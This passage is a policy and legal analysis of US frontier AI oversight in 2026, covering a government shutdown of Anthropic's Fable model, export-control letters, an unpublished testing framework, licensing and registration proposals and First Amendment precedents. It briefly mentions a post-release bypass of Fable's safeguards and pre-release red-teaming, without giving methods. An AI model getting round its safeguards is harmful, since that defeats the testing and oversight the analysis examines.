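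OpenAI agreed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published the next day, said the company had told the government about its partners' participation and was taking a "short-term step" towards wider release, but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Chief executive Sam Altman said the company had made many changes during the talks. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

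Accounts of what happened in between differ. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. A White House official rejected the phrase in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies and that the June order barred mandatory licensing.

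### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It then declined to publish the framework. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. According to The Next Web, the framework itself is unclassified, but only participating companies may see the details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

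Some of the framework's contents leaked. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from August, reports that the framework covers closed but not open models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define "state of the art". Leaving out open models is an odd choice if the aim is to examine dangerous models before release, since open releases are the hardest to undo.

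Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories complained that they could not see it. A start-up cannot easily plan a launch around a threshold it is not allowed to know. With even a crude compute threshold, it could at least work out whether the rules covered it.

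### Whether this was licensing

The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together gave the president control over releases without Congress passing a statute. R Street, which favours free markets, also said the Fable letter was the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed.

The description plainly fits Anthropic, since the letter explicitly imposed a licence requirement. The OpenAI case is harder. The White House is correct that no law obliged the company to wait, but OpenAI received the request while Fable was off the market with no return date, and it could hardly have ignored that. Kessler later removed much of the doubt by telling Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow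 the voluntary path. The request was backed by that threat, so it was voluntary only in a limited sense.

Whether it amounts to a licensing system is less certain, because the evidence is two releases within a month, and the document that would show how officials treat later releases is secret. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its better argument is that, with no public rules, outsiders would not know if officials held back one company's model while letting a rival's through, or named one political party as a trusted partner before an election and left out the other.

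### What a register would have changed

Nobody tested a registration rule in this episode, so we cannot learn from it whether developers would file, how honest their filings would be, or whether making registration a precondition for deployment would work better than a reporting duty. We can still draw some narrower conclusions.

The main benefit of a register is that officials learn a model exists. That would not have helped here, because the government already knew about Fable and had tested it. Amazon's researchers found the problem after release, when they tried something that earlier testers apparently had not, so a filing made before 9 June would not have included the problem.

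Officials would have found it easier to act with a register they could suspend than with a disclosure statement like New York's, which they cannot suspend either. If Congress had copied the rule for food facilities, Lutnick would have had to find a reasonable probability of serious harm, and Anthropic could have had a hearing by Tuesday 16 June. The two sides would still have disagreed about what the jailbreak proved, but under a known standard. A suspension power would not have solved the problem of nationality, because a developer that can't tell its foreign users from its American ones has to close the service to everyone to comply with an order that covers only some of them.

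Something close to licensing appeared in the United States without a register, under a president who had promised not to create licensing. Declining to set up a register is therefore poor protection against licensing, even if registration can grow into it as some fear. Registers could still do harm, since a government with both a register and a loosely defined export power could use the two together.

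### Stopping a model by published rule or by court order

The smallest reform would keep export controls but publish the criteria for them. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could list the technical features that make a model controlled, using an existing category for newly controlled items, so that developers would know in advance when they needed a licence. Providing a controlled model to foreign customers would still require a licence, and that requirement would still rest on the doubtful claim that remote use is an export.

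Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress both want Congress to write the rules. The Center would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a vote by which Congress could overrule the decision. On the scale of legal effects, this is a separate power to suspend, since release stays lawful until officials act. The Center wants the safeguards to apply whatever authority officials use. Otherwise, officials could avoid them by sending another export letter. The disclaimer in the June order failed to protect Anthropic for a similar reason, because it limited only its own section.

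Anthropic's own draft bill would restrain officials further. The company had been circulating it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Unlike a licensing system, the bill would let developers release models without permission, and the government could block a model only by first proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order before a court reviewed it.

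Under Anthropic's rule, the June shutdown would probably not have happened, because officials would have had to persuade a judge that a few software flaws, which other models could also find, threatened a catastrophe. Anyone who thinks the shutdown was a mistake will count that in the bill's favour. But officials would face the same burden with a model that really was dangerous, and they might have only early signs of the danger, or classified evidence they were reluctant to use in court. The developer would also know far more about the model than they did. Judges can at least act within a day in an emergency.

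The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The court requirement supports their criticism, as does the lack of a licence requirement for the outside evaluators who check developers. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

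### Evaluation with a deadline

Another framework from 2026 would create a notice-and-wait system with a compulsory federal evaluation before release. The developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. This is stricter than the June order, which lets developers refuse to take part, and more lenient than China's full filing, under which processing delays also delay the launch.

The deadline spares developers a backlog like the one in US chemicals reviews, but companies could take advantage of a busy office. Suppose the limit is 30 days and the office can test two models at a time. If five companies submit models in the same week, some models will probably reach the market unexamined, and the companies can anticipate this. Officials could also repeatedly restart the review period by calling submissions incomplete. A statute could prevent both abuses by defining a complete submission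 and letting officials extend the period once, for a stated reason.

A deadline settles what happens when officials are late, but leaves open the harder question of what they can do if they finish on time and dislike the result. If the developer may release the model anyway, the rule resembles the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on its milder reading, in which a company must take part in tests but need not pass them. If a bad result blocks the release, the rule in effect requires a licence for every model that officials examine in time, and it needs a pass mark that nobody has yet agreed on.

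Fable is an awkward case for any scheme of this kind. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch. Three days after launch, officials had a report of a bypass they considered serious enough to justify a shutdown. Evaluation before release can find many problems, but a government that relies on it will still want some power to act after release.

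### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in an essay shortly before the June letter that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment found unacceptably dangerous. In November he set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require frontier developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices, and it would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

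This waiting period restricts internal use, which most of the laws described so far barely address. A developer that finished such a model on 1 March could not use it to develop its successor until 30 April, or 30 May under the longer version. The waiting period alone would not stop the developer from selling the model in the meantime. It is meant to give people time to study a model before it speeds up the development of an even stronger one.

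Because officials could block training during the wait, the requirement is more than a delay. It is a form of notice and wait, applied to research instead of release. This makes the plan as a whole much closer to licensing than Anthropic's draft bill of a month earlier, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks, now advising Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some force against the assessments and resident evaluators, which a rich company can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less convincing against the waiting period, which would most disadvantage the company with the strongest model, and that has often been Anthropic. Foreign developers would not have to wait, so unless their countries adopted the same rule, a company only a few months ahead of them would lose much of its lead each time it waited.

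Enforcement would also be difficult. "Much stronger" needs a definition, and training compute alone would be a poor one. Outsiders don't see a company's engineers using an unreleased model, so the evaluators inside the company would have to notice it. They would also need to know when the wait began. A developer could claim in May that it had finished the model in February, and this would be hard to disprove without a dated entry made in an official record when training ended.

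## How US courts treat registration conditions and compelled reports

A developer that challenged a US registration law in court would probably rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If the law bars the developer from releasing a model until it registers, it can argue that the government is stopping it from speaking, which lawyers call a prior restraint. If the law allows the release but requires the developer to file a report, it can argue that the government is forcing it to speak.

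The argument that a registration condition is a prior restraint works only if releasing a model is a kind of speech, which no federal appeals court appears to have decided. The argument that a required report is compelled speech doesn't depend on that question, because a report consists of words whatever it describes. Courts are much more hostile to prior restraints than to rules that make companies disclose commercial facts, so if releasing a model is speech, a registration condition is harder to defend than a reporting duty. If it isn't, the two are similarly hard to defend, because a registration condition also requires the developer to file information.

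### Registering before speaking

In 1943 Texas required union organisers to register with the state before asking anyone to join a union. R. J. Thomas, president of the United Automobile Workers, defied a Texas court order by addressing a meeting of oil workers without registering and asking a man in the audience to join. The court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) the Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four, because a state generally cannot make people register before giving a public speech. The Court rejected Texas's defence that officials had to register anyone who supplied a few personal details.

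The Court reached a similar result in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002). An Ohio village required anyone who went door to door promoting a cause to get a permit from the mayor. The permit was free, and the village routinely issued it to people who filled in a form. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and the justices struck down the requirement eight to one. The requirement made canvassers give up their anonymity and prevented people from spontaneously talking to a neighbour about an election.

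Filing alone satisfied both of these preconditions, as it does under New York's section 1428. New York therefore can't defend its rule just by arguing that officials have no power to refuse a disclosure statement. A better defence is the distinction the Court drew between advocacy and business. In *Thomas* the Court said that a speaker who also collects money may have to register, and in *Watchtower* it suggested that a permit limited to selling and fundraising might have been valid. Section 1428 applies only to companies with large revenues, which are plainly doing business. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would also cover a university that gave its model away, and the university would have a stronger case against the bill.

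Investment advice is closer to what a chatbot does. The SEC revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. Lowe kept publishing newsletters about shares, and the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe without deciding the constitutional question. It read the statute as exempting genuine publications, including Lowe's newsletters, because they gave every subscriber the same general advice. Three justices would have ruled for Lowe on constitutional grounds. In their view, the government may license people who exercise judgement for a particular client, but not people who only publish to the world.

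By that reasoning, a developer that publishes its model's parameters is in Lowe's position, because everyone gets the same file. A hosted chatbot is more like a personal adviser, because it answers each customer's questions. A registration condition would then be easier to defend for hosted services than for open releases. This is unfortunate for safety policy, because developers can't recall a model once they have published it.

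### Encryption code and model parameters

The nearest precedent for published parameters is a 1990s dispute over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The government classed encryption software as a munition and told him to get an export licence, even to post the source code online.

Bernstein won in the district court and again in 1999 before three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The panel held, by two votes to one, that source code was speech in this setting because cryptographers use it to exchange ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an invalid prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no supervision by the courts. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion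 for rehearing by a larger group of judges, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the panel's ruling is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that source code is protected speech, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the algorithms used to train a model are probably speech, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think the model's parameters are probably not speech, because no one reads or debates trillions of individual numbers, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. That makes parameters more like object code, the form of a program that computers run, and the Bernstein panel did not extend protection to object code.

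This is the more likely outcome for a company that uses its parameters only to run a service, but it is less certain for an open release. Researchers download published parameters, analyze them and publish their findings, much as cryptographers did with Snuffle. The argument that nobody can read parameters will also weaken as researchers get better at reading them. The export regulations already exempt widely disseminated software, and a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 controls traces that exemption to First Amendment values.

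### Training runs and chatbot answers

A training run has the weakest claim to be speech, because it communicates nothing to anyone. A developer could answer that the government may not burden the tools of speech either, and cite the Supreme Court's 1983 decision striking down Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. But that tax applied only to the press, and a few papers paid most of it. A rule for training runs above 10^26 operations would apply whether the model writes essays or designs proteins.

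Chatbot answers look much more like speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the answers as the speech of the chatbot's users, even if the program itself has no rights. The First Amendment also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the Post Office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The American reader could win even if the foreign authors had no rights of their own. Developers have an argument too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression, and training a model to answer in a certain way involves similar choices.

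On this view, a licence to release a model looks like a licence to publish. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that the law normally deals with defamation or fraud after publication. It says that even the narrow requirement that former national security officials submit their books for review has led to years of disputes. FIRE, a free-speech group, likewise calls AI tools expressive and wants officials to first use existing laws against unlawful conduct.

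The opposing argument is that safety rules regulate what models do. On this view, an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers isn't expressing an opinion, and an order to switch it off is no more censorship than an order to close a dangerous factory. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's death, a federal trial judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

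The answer probably depends on the danger. Hacking by an AI agent is conduct, but Mark and Scher accept that a rule against instructions for making a weapon would regulate speech by its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such rules, so the government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government usually loses, but in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving disputes.

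A register based on compute largely avoids this difficulty because the number of operations in a training run has nothing to do with the views or topics in the model's answers. Even a court that considered models to be speech would probably treat the rule as content-neutral and apply a milder test. A system that admits a model only after officials approve its answers, as China's does, would be very hard to defend in a US court.

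### What officials need before they refuse or suspend

When a law makes people get permission to speak, courts look closely at the procedure. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted Freedman anyway. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time and either grant the licence or go to court, where the censor must prove its case and the judge must rule promptly.

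Mark and Scher draw four requirements for AI licensing from *Freedman* and later cases: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify refusals. They think a licensing scheme that met these requirements would probably survive in court. The Supreme Court held in a 2002 case about events in Chicago's parks that a content-neutral permit rule needs fewer safeguards, but such a rule must still include standards that limit officials' discretion.

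A filing that officials must accept avoids most of these problems. Officials have no decision to delay and no discretion to use against a developer whose politics or products they dislike, and the developer knows in advance that it can release its model. A developer could still object, citing *Thomas* and *Watchtower*, that speakers should not have to file at all, but a large company selling a product will struggle to make that argument. Under a notice-and-wait rule, officials have some discretion, but the developer can proceed if they do not respond in time. The arrangement most vulnerable to legal challenge is a licence with a deadline that officials can miss without consequence, as the EPA does when reviewing new chemicals.

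The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could also be vulnerable in court. Courts could hear only constitutional claims during the 45 days of a provisional order, so a developer would have a strong reason to call the order a prior restraint, even if its real complaint were something else. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court allowed customs officers 14 days to start a court case and 60 more days for a decision. The total is longer than 45 days, but the government had to start the case, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave that to the developer.

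Even if models are not speech, the Constitution forbids officials to take away a valuable legal right without due process, which usually means notice and a hearing. Sometimes the hearing can come afterwards. New York's racing authorities suspended a horse trainer, John Barchi, for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the immediate suspension but found the procedure unconstitutional, because Barchi could have served the full 15 days before anyone decided whether he was at fault. The food-facility rule, which provides a hearing within two business days, would easily meet this requirement. A suspension that closed an AI service for a month before any hearing probably would not, unless the danger was severe.

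Due process protects only people who already have a legal entitlement. Mark and Scher therefore want the law to state what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This is simple under a filing rule, because anyone who files correctly is entitled to registration. If officials may refuse a licence at their discretion, an applicant has no entitlement to it, so due process gives little protection before approval. But if models are speech, that discretion also makes the licence vulnerable under the First Amendment.

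### When the government may compel a report

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they would still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to disclose those costs. Under the *Zauderer* test, the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that most disclosure laws survive this test.

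The Court narrowed the lenient test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post notices about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that the lenient test did not apply, partly because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since argued that many kinds of reports also concern controversial subjects. If the lenient test doesn't apply but the report is still commercial speech, courts use intermediate scrutiny, and the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. If the report isn't commercial speech, courts use strict scrutiny.

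In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked California's requirement that social media companies report to the Attorney General twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court reasoned that the reports made companies take positions on fiercely disputed subjects. It suggested that the state could still make companies publish the moderation policies they already had. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement that companies write reports on how their online products might harm children. The First Amendment applied even though California had promised to keep those reports confidential. Confidentiality would therefore not exempt the register that Hadfield proposes from First Amendment review.

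States have had more success defending laws that require companies to report business facts. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report costs, profits and the reasons for large price increases to a state agency. The court treated the reports as commercial speech and held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny, although one of the three judges considered some of the required explanations unconstitutional. Part of the Appeal's *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* concluded that reports to the government would face strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit only if they required a political or ideological statement.

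That now looks too favourable to the states. On 9 November 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 on two California climate laws. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that the state probably could not constitutionally require reports on the emissions of suppliers and customers, or on how climate change might affect a company's finances, because these required predictions and subjective judgements. The dissenting judge would have blocked the emissions reports altogether.

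No court has applied these rulings to a frontier AI register, but they suggest how one might divide up a filing:

| Contents of the filing | Closest ruling | Likely result in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Company details and training compute | A company's own emissions (allowed) | Probably valid |
| Safety tests the developer ran, and the results | Drug companies' costs and reasons for price increases (allowed) | Probably valid if limited to what the developer did and found |
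| Harm that customers might do with the model | Emissions of suppliers and customers (probably unconstitutional) | Doubtful |
| The chance of a future catastrophe | Financial risks from climate change (probably unconstitutional) | Doubtful |

The last row is a problem for the catastrophic-risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires. The state can answer that developers choose their own methods and describe their own products, which is closer to publishing an existing policy than to taking sides in a public dispute. Reports on models used internally would be harder to defend, because courts usually call a disclosure commercial when it helps someone decide whether to buy, and those models aren't for sale. The state would have to argue that investors need the information, as it did with emissions disclosures.

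### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

A case now before the Ninth Circuit may settle some of these questions. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Swift (2026) describes the case as the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

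On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's case against it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the order. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its chatbot's opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. He also rejected xAI's argument that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, noting that xAI used the word with ease in its own complaint.

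However, Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to California's law instead of the lenient test, because he considered the case too far from misleading advertisements. Under intermediate scrutiny, he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. A fuller record might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers, or that the law demands more than necessary.

The parties dispute which test applies. SpaceXAI wants strict scrutiny, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling in the company's favour could endanger SB 53, the Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act. California says the summaries are ordinary commercial speech, and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) presents a brief arguing that users need this information as consumers and citizens. The appeal judges heard the case on 18 November. According to *9th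 Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026), they seemed sceptical of the company and cited the drug-price and climate decisions. They had published no ruling by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

Their decision will not bind the courts that would hear a challenge to the New York or Illinois laws. New York's federal appeals court has applied the lenient test more readily, as when it upheld calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2009. No lawsuit over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the June 2026 export controls appears to have produced a ruling yet. Mondaq suggests that the federal government might attack the RAISE Act for forcing developers to adopt a state's "ideological" safety standards, but that objection would be weak against a form listing owners and telephone numbers.

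SpaceXAI also argues that publishing the summaries would destroy its trade secrets, and that the government must pay for property it takes. Oregon's experience suggests that companies would claim trade secrecy often. By May 2020 drug companies had made 4,865 such claims there in 1,112 reports, more than four per report. The Ninth Circuit rejected their general claim for compensation, and Oregon had never published anything a company had marked as secret. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a company may be owed compensation if the government publishes secrets it had promised to keep, but not if the company knew when it filed that publication was possible. A statute creating a register should therefore specify from the start what officials may publish.

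If a legislature made release depend on a full risk assessment and a court struck down the assessment requirement, the condition could become invalid too. The *Sanchez* judges sent California's emissions law back to a lower court to decide whether the valid reporting requirements can remain in force without the invalid ones. New York and Illinois avoid this risk by making only the disclosure statement a condition of release. That condition would probably survive even if a court struck down their risk reports.
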